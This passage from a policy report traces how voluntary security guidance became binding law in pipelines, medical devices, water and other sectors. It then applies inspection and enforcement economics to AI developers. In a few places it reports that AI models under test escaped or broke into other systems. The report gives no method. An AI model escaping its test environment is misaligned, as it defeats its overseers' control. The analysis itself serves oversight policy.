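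The guidance wasn't binding, but an FDA reviewer could ask why an application had no threat analysis, and a company waiting for permission to sell its product had good reason to supply one. The guidance therefore became a regulatory expectation well before it became law. Outsiders can't easily tell how many manufacturers followed it, because much of an application is confidential.

The FDA said in 2018 that it might seek new powers to require medical device manufacturers to make their devices updatable and to supply a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components. Members of Congress introduced a similar bill in 2022, and later that year Congress put a version of it into a large spending law. No single attack explains why Congress acted. The president signed the law on 29 December 2022. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) explains that the new provision,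 section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, took effect 90 days later.

Section 524B applies to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. An applicant must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of its security, and make updates available. It must release updates quickly for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. According to JD Supra's *FDA issues implementation guidance*, the applicant must also supply a list of the device's software components, including open-source and off-the-shelf software.

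If researchers find a flaw in widely used encryption software, a hospital with lists of the software in its devices can look up which of its infusion pumps contain it, instead of asking each manufacturer and waiting. The FDA hadn't recommended these lists in 2014 and added them in later drafts, so the advice that became law wasn't necessarily the oldest.

Most of the technical detail stayed in guidance. In 2023 the FDA replaced its 2014 document with a new version on secure design and the contents of applications, according to its *CDRH recognizes 10 year anniversary cybersecurity program*. A manufacturer can still use another method, but it must persuade a reviewer that the method provides the assurance the statute requires. The EU Code works much the same way for AI developers.

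The FDA phased in the sanction. According to an FDA notice in the Federal Register, until 1 October 2023 the agency generally didn't intend to reject an application only because the new information was missing, and would work with applicants to fix it. Since then it can refuse to accept an incomplete application. The manufacturer has to supply what is missing before it can sell the product, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the device is dangerous or argue in court about the size of a fine. But the requirements don't apply retroactively, as HealthITSecurity notes, so hospitals may use older devices for many years. The FDA doesn't routinely publish its refusals, and there is no well-known first case.

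American regulators can't simply copy this approach for AI, because developers don't need permission to release a model. Congress would first have to require it. A government department could apply a similar check on a smaller scale by rejecting any bid for an AI contract that didn't describe, for example, how the developer isolates its tests.

### Pipelines in the United States

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of US oil and gas pipelines. For about a decade it relied on voluntary guidelines, which it issued in 2011 and revised in 2018. The most demanding measures applied to "critical facilities", and each operator decided which of its facilities were critical. In December 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had identified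 no critical facilities.

On 7 May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut its pipeline for several days, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

TSA issued its first emergency directive within three weeks. Operators had to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with TSA's voluntary guidelines, then report any gaps within 30 days. The guidelines were still not binding, but operators were now legally required to report how far they departed from them.

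A second directive, in July 2021, imposed specific security measures. TSA could move this fast because a federal statute requires it to skip public notice and comment if it decides it must issue a directive immediately to protect transport security. *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, a later version of the directive, quotes the provision.

The agency's speed caused problems. It sent the second directive straight to operators and restricted its disclosure, which made it harder for companies to cooperate and for outsiders to scrutinise the rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022). One rule required operators to reset the passwords on all their industrial systems within a fairly short time. An office can do this overnight by making staff choose new passwords when they log in, but a pipeline may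 have controllers at remote pumping stations that run day and night, and an engineer might have to visit each one.

So many operators asked for workarounds or more time that the requests overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team, according to a Politico report cited by SecurityWeek. Operators told the agency that many of the requirements were unworkable on their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022).

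TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022. TSA (2022) says it developed the new version with extensive input from industry and federal partners, and calls the measures "performance-based – rather than prescriptive". Utility Dive reports that operators must produce a cybersecurity implementation plan, an incident response plan and a programme for testing their defences. The new directive sets goals, such as keeping a pipeline running safely when attackers are inside the company's office network, and operators propose how to meet them. Once TSA approves an operator's implementation plan, it inspects the operator against that plan.

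SB 53 works similarly, but California has no power to approve an AI developer's framework, whereas TSA can reject a weak plan before it takes effect. TSA's approach is stronger, but it requires staff who understand pipelines well enough to spot a weak plan. An AI regulator would need staff who understand how developers store model weights and isolate their tests, and such people can earn far more at AI companies.

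The pipeline case also shows that precise rules can cause trouble when they don't fit the systems they cover. TSA's reset rule treated pumping stations as if they were offices, a problem that asking operators first might have revealed. Britain's password rule is just as precise, but it suits almost any new product, and manufacturers found it straightforward. If a regulator required every AI developer to have two officers approve each address a test model can reach, some networks might be unable to work that way.

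TSA had at least limited the damage by giving its directives an expiry date, so it had to reconsider them within twelve months, whereas a bad permanent rule can last for years. It has since renewed the directives repeatedly, said it intends to make the requirements permanent, and proposed a permanent rule in November 2024. Operators who break the directives risk civil penalties, though no such penalty seems to be public.

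### Disinformation in the EU

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, along with advertising trade bodies. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The signatories' promises included labeling political advertising, acting against fake accounts and supporting independent research. The code is the closest European precedent for making technology companies' joint promises part of a legal regime, although it isn't about cybersecurity.

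The European Commission assessed the code in September 2020 and found that signatories applied it unevenly. They also reported on it without common indicators, so the Commission couldn't judge how well it was working. A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures. It called for more detailed reports, including figures for individual EU countries.

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act later that year. It requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Concern about disinformation during elections and the Covid-19 pandemic helped build support for the law, but no single event prompted it.

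Twitter left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, about three months before the Digital Services Act's duties began to apply to the company. The European Commission replied that Twitter would still have to obey the Act.

In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as an official code of conduct under the Act, with effect from 1 July 2025. Companies can still decline to sign, but the Commission can use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has done enough about disinformation. The Act also requires platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the audit must cover any commitments made under the code, which signatories used to report on themselves.

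Companies could choose which commitments to accept, and some accepted fewer as the change approached. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it wouldn't adopt the code's commitments on fact-checking. Google probably had other motives too, since American platforms were retreating from fact-checking at home. Even so, the timing supports the worry that companies will promise less once a regulator can use a promise against them. The same could happen to the Accord if Congress made audits of its commitments compulsory.

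In December 2025, the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter), because the company's blue check marks misled users, its public archive of advertisements was inadequate and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. Leaving the code didn't protect X, because these duties come from the Act itself. The Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content and manipulated information. It is easier to show that an archive lacks required information than that a platform did too little about disinformation.

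### What predicted which parts became binding

The table counts from the first guidance or code to the first date on which a binding duty applied.

| | Smart devices, UK | Medical devices, US | Pipelines, US | Disinformation, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance | October 2018 | October 2014 | 2011 | October 2018 |
| Binding duty | April 2024 | March 2023 | May 2021 | August 2023 |
| Time between them | 5½ years | 8½ years | About 10 years | Nearly 5 years |
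| Trigger | Slow voluntary uptake | The FDA's request for more power | The attack on Colonial | A wider law on online platforms |
| Share carried over | 3 of 13 guidelines, two of them only in part | A few duties; most detail stayed in guidance | Not countable, because TSA restricted the 2021 text | Parallel duties on ad archives and data access; the rest serves as a benchmark |
| Main sanction | Fine of up to £10 million or 4% of turnover; recall | Refusal of the application | Civil penalties | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
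| First public enforcement | None found in the year to March 2026 | None well known | None known | €120 million fine, December 2025 |

The number of companies already following a practice did not reliably predict whether it became law. Fewer than 2% of the products that Which? examined came with clear information on updates, and Parliament made that information compulsory. California, by contrast, required AI safety frameworks when the leading developers already published them. Legislators may act because good companies have shown that a practice is workable, or because most companies have ignored it.

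Guidance was more likely to become binding when outsiders could check whether companies followed it. It is easy to tell whether a company has provided a published contact, a list of software components or an advertising archive, and each of these became a separate duty. Guidance that takes judgement to assess could also become binding, but mainly where a regulator had the staff to assess it. FDA reviewers consider whether a manufacturer has given reasonable assurance of security, TSA staff approve pipeline operators' plans, and the Commission assesses how platforms reduce risk. By contrast, OPSS oversees hundreds of thousands of businesses, and its rules on connected devices require little judgement from inspectors.

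For AI, this suggests that duties to report incidents, name an auditor or keep a register of model weights are the most likely to become law unchanged. A requirement for "robust internal controls" could also become law, but it would mean little unless the same statute gave someone the power and staff to decide what counts as robust.

A serious attack seems to affect the timing of a rule more than its quality. Within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, TSA turned a decade of voluntary guidelines into binding duties, and it had to rewrite the most detailed ones a year later. After the Mirai attack, British officials had no emergency power over device makers and spent more than seven years consulting, measuring uptake and legislating. The British rules drew fewer complaints about workability, but they also require less.

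AI has already gone from voluntary commitments to binding rules faster than any of these industries did. SB 53 took effect about two and a half years after the first White House commitments, half the time the quickest case in the table took. One reason may be that several governments are competing to set the rules. Another is that legislators could copy frameworks that companies had already written.

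This section covers these four cases because they ended in binding rules, so they can't show how often guidance becomes law. They also can't properly test the explanations, because plenty of guidance that never became binding may also have been easy to check, and some of it may have had a determined agency pushing for it or followed a major attack.

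## Where guidance failed to become enforceable

US agencies have sometimes tried to turn security guidance into legal duties and failed. In the chemical industry, the government even lost the power to enforce security rules that had been binding for 16 years.

### Why guidance can't bind companies by itself

A US federal agency can create a new legal duty only if Congress has authorized it to, and it normally has to follow the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, lets anyone comment on it, and responds to the significant comments when it issues the final text. The result, called a legislative rule, binds companies much as a statute does.

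The Act exempts two kinds of guidance: policy statements, in which an agency explains how it plans to use its discretion, and interpretive rules, in which it explains what it thinks existing law requires. An agency can issue both quickly, but it can't use either to create a new legal duty.

Suppose a statute required developers to keep "adequate" control of models under test. An agency could state in an interpretive rule that control isn't adequate if the test network has an open internet connection, and a judge could later agree or disagree. If the agency instead told every developer to file its connection logs each quarter, it would struggle to derive that duty from the word "adequate". A court would probably treat the instruction as a legislative rule issued without the required notice and comment.

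Many agency documents are hard to classify as binding or nonbinding. According to *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (Parrillo, 2019), courts mostly look at whether a document uses mandatory words such as "shall", and much less at how rigidly officials apply it. Agency lawyers have learned to avoid those words.

A company can also escape a penalty if it had no fair notice of what the law required. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two television networks because the FCC had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired. Non-binding guidance can help an agency show that a company had fair notice, as it did when the FTC sued Wyndham.

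In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* made it riskier for agencies to stretch old statutes. For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

The decision changed little for guidance itself, which rarely received that deference. It matters more when an agency tries to turn its guidance into a legislative rule, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because it is plausible. If Congress has clearly left a question to the agency, courts will still respect its answer within limits. But the FTC Act dates from 1914, and a judge would now decide independently whether an "unfair" practice includes letting a model escape from a test.

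### Why companies follow guidance anyway

Between September 2016 and July 2017, Parrillo interviewed 135 people about guidance in eight areas of regulation, including medicines, banking and workplace safety. About a quarter worked for agencies, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. He began with well-connected contacts and asked each for more names, so his interviewees weren't a random sample. He also didn't measure how many companies comply, so the study is better at explaining why companies follow guidance than at showing how often they do.

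He found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but not in every industry. Parrillo traces the pressure to four sources:

- The company needs the agency's approval for something valuable, such as a permit.
- The agency inspects the company often, so the company wants officials to trust it.
- The company employs compliance officers, whose careers depend partly on good relations with the agency.
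- The agency is likely to catch violations, and the resulting case would be expensive.

Guidance under the Clean Water Act explains which land needs a permit before an owner can discharge pollutants there. An environmental lawyer told Parrillo that this guidance might work almost as well as a legislative rule when owners ask officials whether they need a permit. But if owners build without asking, the government has to prove each case from scratch, and the guidance might not persuade the judge.

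Workplace safety guidance has much less influence outside large companies. The federal safety agency has so few inspectors that interviewees estimated the average employer would see one every 70 to 140 years.

Parrillo also found that FTC guidance had little effect on companies. David Vladeck, who used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told him that the agency sued about 25 debt-settlement scammers one by one, but many others carried on. The scams declined only after the FTC made a binding rule that let it bring cases quickly. Vladeck said the FTC could usually win against a reputable company only if the company fell below an accepted industry norm, so guidance couldn't raise the norm.

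Vladeck's account is discouraging for anyone who hopes the FTC can improve AI security through guidance alone. Developers don't need the agency's permission to release a model, and it doesn't inspect them regularly. But the handful of frontier developers are much easier to watch than thousands of scammers, and the largest have compliance staff and federal customers. They would probably follow FTC guidance more closely than his account suggests, at least when the guidance describes something their competitors already do.

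Parrillo disagrees with critics who think agencies use guidance to coerce companies on purpose. Officials often refuse to make an exception for one company because its competitors would complain or ask for the same treatment. He recommends that agencies explain each exception in writing and apply it to similar cases. For example, if an AI regulator let one developer replace an isolated test network with another safeguard, it would publish the reason and offer the same option to developers in similar situations.

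### Water systems

States regularly inspect public water systems through sanitary surveys. On 3 March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent states a memorandum telling them that regulations already required these inspections to cover cybersecurity. States had to evaluate operational technology, meaning the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves, either in the survey or through an equivalent process. Utilities would have had to fix any weaknesses the inspections found, according to JD Supra.

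The EPA called the memorandum an interpretation, so it didn't use notice and comment. The law firm Mitchell Williams reports that Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged it in a federal appeals court on 17 April, arguing that it was a new rule. Water utilities' associations also argued that the EPA had bypassed the process Congress created for water cybersecurity, according to AWWA, one of those associations. Under a 2018 law, all but the smallest water systems must assess their own risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. That law made it harder for the EPA to claim that older law already required states to check water systems' cybersecurity.

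The associations also objected on practical grounds, arguing that state inspectors lacked cybersecurity expertise and that the public notification requirements for sanitary surveys could reveal a utility's weaknesses to attackers.

The court put the memorandum on hold on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October because of the litigation. Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, encouraged states to carry out the reviews voluntarily instead. The EPA's web page *Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys* still recorded the withdrawal in March 2026.

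The EPA lacked secure statutory authority. No court ruled on whether the memorandum was lawful, so the case doesn't prove that the agency was wrong. But it had difficulty even a year before *Loper Bright*, when judges still gave more weight to agencies' readings of the law. Notice and comment would have answered the procedural complaint but not the argument about what Congress had authorised. The EPA also depended on states to carry out the inspections, and three of them were suing it.

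### Self-driving cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. In 2017 it asked companies developing self-driving cars to publish voluntary safety self-assessments covering 12 subjects, including cybersecurity and what the car does when its system fails.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, found that few companies had produced self-assessments. By November 2019 only 16 had filed one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). The count later reached 23 out of 66 permit holders. In FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, an NTSB official said some reports were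 detailed but others were "marketing brochures".

NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit the self-assessment reports before testing on public roads, and that it evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge the information from a safety perspective. That was a fair reason not to grade the reports but a weaker one for not requiring them, since collecting them from every company would have helped officials work out what to measure. An August 2026 copy of NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes the self-assessments as having "very limited benefit".

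NHTSA had the powers and staff of an established regulator, but its guidance lacked a measurable requirement. Companies had no way to show that they had met the 12 safety goals.

NHTSA had much more success when it required companies to report crashes. In June 2021 it ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relied on an existing statute that lets the agency require any person to file reports "by general or special order", so it didn't need a new law. The agency also didn't have to decide what makes a self-driving car safe.

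The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash, covers prototypes, and gives companies five days to report a serious crash. The five days start when a company hears of the crash from any source, including the press, even if it hasn't verified the account. A company that breaks the order risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The White House task force's October 2026 demand for AI incident reports did not specify a penalty.

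NHTSA has also enforced the order. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise gave NHTSA a video of the incident, but its first two written reports left out the dragging. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report every 90 days on how it assessed safety, including its specific metrics and thresholds. NHTSA thus obtained from one company the kind of measurements its voluntary guidance had never specified.

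Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the FTC a power with almost the same wording. The agency can require companies, "by general or special orders", to file reports or answer specific questions. It has mostly used this power for one-off studies, but it could try to order frontier developers to report whenever a model under test reaches an unauthorised system.

NHTSA already requires crash reports and is now trying to write a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation also asked Congress in July 2026 to make safety management systems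 mandatory. If NHTSA finishes the standard, it will come roughly a decade after the voluntary guidance.

### Chemical plants

The federal programme for chemical plant security had nearly everything the water memorandum lacked. Congress authorised it in 2006, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because terrorists could steal dangerous chemicals or release them near a city. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security issued binding rules that required high-risk facilities to write security plans meeting 18 performance standards, including one on cybersecurity. Federal inspectors checked whether facilities followed their plans. The programme covered more than 3,000 facilities by 2023.

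Congress never made the programme permanent and had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority expired on 28 July. Inspectors could no longer enforce the standards, and facilities could no longer use the programme to check workers against the federal terrorist watch list. The government asked facilities to keep their security measures voluntarily. Congress doesn't appear to have restored the programme since.

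The extension lacked political support, even though almost every member of the House voted for it. Supporters in the Senate didn't give the bill enough priority to overcome one objection before the deadline, so the statutory authority lapsed.

An AI law with an expiry date would face the same danger. Expiry dates can be useful. For example, one made TSA reconsider its badly designed pipeline rules within a year. But TSA could renew its own directives, while only Congress could renew the chemical programme.

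### The Secure by Design pledge

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched the Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 software companies, and many more joined later. Like the AI commitments, it consists of public security promises that companies made at the government's invitation. Signatories agreed to work towards seven goals within a year, such as reducing default passwords and increasing the use of multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

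The goals called for measurable progress, but most set no minimum. A company that raised the share of customers using multi-factor authentication from 2% to 3% could say it had made progress. Companies also chose how to measure their own progress, so outsiders couldn't easily compare results.

Some signatories reported improvements. Amazon Web Services, for example, made multi-factor authentication compulsory for its customers' most powerful accounts. But it had announced that plan in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, so the pledge can't have been the original reason.

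The pledge does not seem to have led to any binding requirements. The nearest attempt was a separate order that President Biden signed in January 2025, which would have required the government's software suppliers to submit evidence of secure development for CISA to check. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025.

The pledge had no enforcer. It wasn't legally binding, and CISA had no power to penalise a signatory that made no progress. The FTC could have pursued a signatory for a false progress report, but probably not for failing to report at all.

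### How to test new AI security guidance

A reader can use five questions to judge whether a new document on AI security would survive a challenge:

1. Which statute does the agency rely on, and do its words cover this company and this conduct? If the answer depends on a creative reading of an old law, expect a court to read the law for itself.
2. Does the document add a duty? If it does, check whether the agency used notice and comment or a specific power to issue orders.
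3. Could two inspectors look at the same evidence and agree on whether the company complied?
4. Who can impose a penalty, and do they have the staff and the will to do it?
5. Does the authority expire, and who has to act to renew it?

Three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices in October 2026, but these did not become enforceable because none of the agencies has general authority to penalise AI developers.

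An FTC order under section 6(b) would work better. If it required a company to report within five days whenever a test model connected to an unapproved address, inspectors could check compliance against the connection logs, and the FTC could go to court if the company refused to report. The FTC's section 6(b) power has no expiry date. A developer's best argument would probably be that Congress meant the power for studies, not for a permanent reporting system. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide that question without deferring to the FTC.

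## Whom and what regulators should check first

Even an agency with a secure statute and a clear rule has to decide where to send its inspectors. Just over 40 people work in the EU AI Office's safety unit, and no American agency seems to have a permanent team that inspects AI developers. Examining how one developer isolates its tests could take several specialists weeks.

### Four places to start

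An agency could begin with signatories that may have broken a promise. Inspectors can work out from the promise which records should exist, and if the promise was false, consumer protection law may already cover it. Ignoring broken promises would also hurt the companies that keep theirs, because customers couldn't tell which companies had kept their promises. But if agencies inspect only signatories, a company can avoid inspection by not signing.

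This is a good reason to look at companies that promised nothing. They may have no outside auditor and no published framework, so an inspector could be the first outsider to see how they run their tests. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs*, a review of how under-funded agencies can choose whom to audit, points out that inspections can also protect companies that spend money on compliance from rivals that don't. However, inspectors may have no claim to compare with these companies' logs, and some of the companies will be small developers whose models couldn't do much damage.

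Companies that have had an incident are a more obvious target. The FTC and the European Commission both asked OpenAI and Anthropic detailed questions after their models escaped. But companies that test more and read their logs also find more incidents. If regulators inspect companies because they admit to incidents, companies have a reason to stop looking for them.

The remaining option is to start at every company with whatever is easiest to verify. An inspector might need only a few days at each developer to compare the register of model weights with the servers, and the result would be hard to dispute in court. But companies learn what inspectors check, so a developer could keep a perfect register and neglect its test network.

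### When it pays to comply

In a simple economic model of inspections, a company that cares only about money complies when the cost of complying (C) is at most the chance of an inspection (p) times the penalty if the inspector finds a breach (F). If isolating a test network costs 10 and the penalty for failing to do so is 20, the company will isolate it only if the chance of an inspection is at least 50%.

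The model predicts more lawbreaking than occurs. Heyes and Rickman (1999) note in *Regulatory Dealing* that the EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed and that expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance. Yet firms complied much of the time.

The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. In his scheme, an agency divides firms into two groups and inspects one of them more often, with heavier fines. A firm in the lightly watched group moves to the closely watched one if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and can return after an inspection finds it in compliance. A firm that breaks the rules therefore risks closer scrutiny as well as a fine.

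In an invented example, ten AI developers could have signed a pledge to isolate their tests, and five did. Isolation costs each company 10, the fine is 20, and the agency can carry out four audits a year.

| How the agency uses its four audits | Chance of an audit | Cost of getting caught | Expected cost of a breach | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal auditing: all ten companies | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | No |
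| Lighter auditing for signing: five signatories | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | No |
| Lighter auditing for signing: five others | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Lighter auditing that a company can lose: five signatories | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Yes |
| Lighter auditing that a company can lose: five others | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Yes |

Auditing every company equally fails because a breach costs a company 8 on average, less than the 10 it costs to comply. Auditing the signatories less gets the other five companies to comply, but it gives the signatories even less reason to keep their promise. A company that plans to break the pledge also gains the most from signing it.

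In the last two rows, a signatory caught in a breach pays the fine of 20 and moves to the watched group, which costs it another 40. That 40 could come from more frequent inspections, monthly log filings, delayed launches and lost customers. A signatory that commits a breach now has a 0.2 chance of losing 60, or 12 on average, so all ten companies comply even though the agency still carries out only four audits.

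Lighter scrutiny should therefore depend on what a company does, not just on whether it signs a pledge. The example is also harsh on the five non-signatories, which start in the watched group without having broken any rule. If all ten companies started in the lightly watched group and faced the same extra cost of 40, a one-in-six chance of an audit would be enough to make each of them comply. That takes fewer than two audits a year and leaves the rest for companies that get caught.

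### How the scheme can fail

The agency needs enough auditors to keep its threat credible. Suppose it catches two signatories in the same year and moves both to the watched group. Auditing the three remaining signatories at a rate of 0.2 each uses 0.6 audits, which leaves 3.4 for the seven watched companies. The expected cost of a breach in that group then falls to about 9.7, just below the cost of complying, so all seven have a reason to stop complying. To prevent this, the agency has to let companies with clean inspections leave the group or find more auditors.

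An inspection may also miss a breach, or detect it without producing enough evidence for a penalty (Heyes, 1994). If inspectors can prove only half the breaches at the companies they audit, the signatory's expected cost of a breach falls from 12 to 6 and it stops complying. A precise promise raises the chance that an inspection leads to a penalty.

In a laboratory experiment, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether inspections had found them complying. Compliance changed less sharply than expected under Harrington's model, a gap the researchers could explain by assuming that people make imperfect decisions. An agency should therefore leave a wider margin than the example's 12 against 10.

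Heyes and Rickman offer an explanation for compliance besides Harrington's scheme, suggesting that an agency may tolerate breaches in some areas in return for better compliance in others. An AI regulator might overlook a late report from a developer that agreed to stricter test isolation. This could work well in private, but a rival that had filed its report on time could fairly ask why the agency treated the two developers differently.

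### What happened to companies that volunteered

The best evidence on whether inspectors go easier on companies that volunteer comes from the EPA's 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, which mainly attracted large companies. The EPA said participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning joining wouldn't reduce a company's inspections and staying out wouldn't increase them.

Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested this using records on 319 manufacturing companies and their 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They compared inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, allowing for differences such as company size, past violations and local conditions. They estimated that by 1995 participation had cut the number of inspections at a facility by 37%. Using a different statistical model, they estimated that the chance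 of any inspection fell by 26%. The chance of an enforcement action was 44% lower.

Some companies seem to have joined the programme for this reason. An enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

It is less certain whether the volunteers deserved lighter treatment. Innes and Sam estimate that the programme cut toxic releases by more than 45% of participants' 1990 emissions. But they report that an earlier study put the reduction below 19%, and that another found no effect after allowing for changes over time. They also estimate that 70% to 85% of the improvement came in 1992, the programme's first full year, when inspections had hardly changed. By 1995 participants were getting far fewer inspections and making little further improvement. To avoid this, an agency should make companies requalify for lighter scrutiny each year.

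The EPA could at least track participants' releases in a public register, and more than 82% of participants had set specific reduction targets. An AI regulator that relaxed its inspections of the Accord's signatories would have no such register or targets to help it notice if they were getting worse.

### Reporting a violation is better evidence than signing

Joining a programme takes little effort, so careless companies can do it as easily as careful ones. Admitting to a violation is riskier, because it gives the agency evidence against the company and may attract press attention. A regulator can therefore learn more about a company from an admission than from its membership.

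The EPA's Audit Policy reduces penalties for facilities that monitor their own compliance and disclose the violations they find. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated disclosures as a sign that a firm was policing itself well and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. Firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves also improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests they had earned the lighter treatment.

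Toffel and Short (2008), an earlier working paper on the Audit Policy, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. But it found strong evidence of both effects only at facilities that already had clean records. Facilities with poor records showed no clear improvement, and regulators didn't significantly reduce their scrutiny of them. Inspectors seem to have told the two groups apart fairly well.

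*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

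None of these studies assigned companies to programmes at random, so careful companies may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. Factories are also easier to inspect than AI laboratories. Still, the results all support treating a commitment as more believable when it comes from a company that already complied and still gets inspections.

For AI, that counts against suspending inspections of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta because they signed the Accord. Their models had already broken into other systems. The companies' disclosures deserve some credit, but an agency can give it by reducing a penalty while continuing to inspect.

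### How much leniency to offer

Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain why an agency might reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. The agency saves the cost of finding them, and the company trades the risk of a large penalty for a smaller, certain one.

For a company in the watched group from the earlier example, complying costs 10, while breaking the rule and hiding it costs 12 on average (a 0.6 chance of a fine of 20). If the agency charges 11 for a breach that the company reports, reporting a breach costs less than hiding it, but complying is still the cheapest choice. If the agency charges only 5, the cheapest choice is to skip the safeguard and report the breach.

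An accident is different because the company didn't choose it. An agency could be more lenient with a developer whose contractor misconfigured a test than with one that left a network open to save money. The agency would need internal messages to tell these cases apart, so it should make leniency depend on getting the full record.

Companies may also report minor problems and leave out serious ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% of the Audit Policy disclosures they studied concerned reporting and record-keeping violations. They speculated that some companies might disclose minor problems to distract inspectors from larger ones. An AI developer could likewise report 40 harmless connections to a weather site and leave out one login to a hospital. Inspectors can guard against this by choosing some logs themselves.

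The offer also depends on a real chance of getting caught. In an early version of their research, Toffel and Short (2007) found that companies report themselves most when they fear detection. If regulators cut inspections because more reports are arriving, they could therefore receive fewer reports.

### Moving up the ladder

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining cooperation with punishment. An agency starts with persuasion. If a company doesn't cooperate, the agency issues a warning, then imposes civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It returns to milder measures when the company improves. The possibility of severe sanctions makes companies take persuasion more seriously.

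The European Commission has most of the range of enforcement measures it needs, from requesting information to removing a model from the market. The US government has few options between warnings from the White House task force and export controls, which officials reportedly used to restrict Anthropic's most advanced models. Officials are unlikely to take a model away from thousands of customers because an incident report was ten days late, and developers know this. A modest fine for late reporting would be a more believable threat. California can already impose one, but only for incidents that fit its narrow definition.

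Some evidence suggests that agencies shouldn't rely on their mildest enforcement measures for long. In a study of water pollution enforcement, Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Much of this reduction came through the regulator's reputation, because other companies noticed the fine too. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations far less than an additional fine.

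This suggests that a regulator should follow up a serious breach with a public penalty, even if the company has agreed to fix the problem. Inspections are still useful, since an agency often needs one before it can impose a fine. The FTC is badly placed to impose public penalties because it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. State attorneys general and the Commission have more freedom.

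### Ranking the AI security promises

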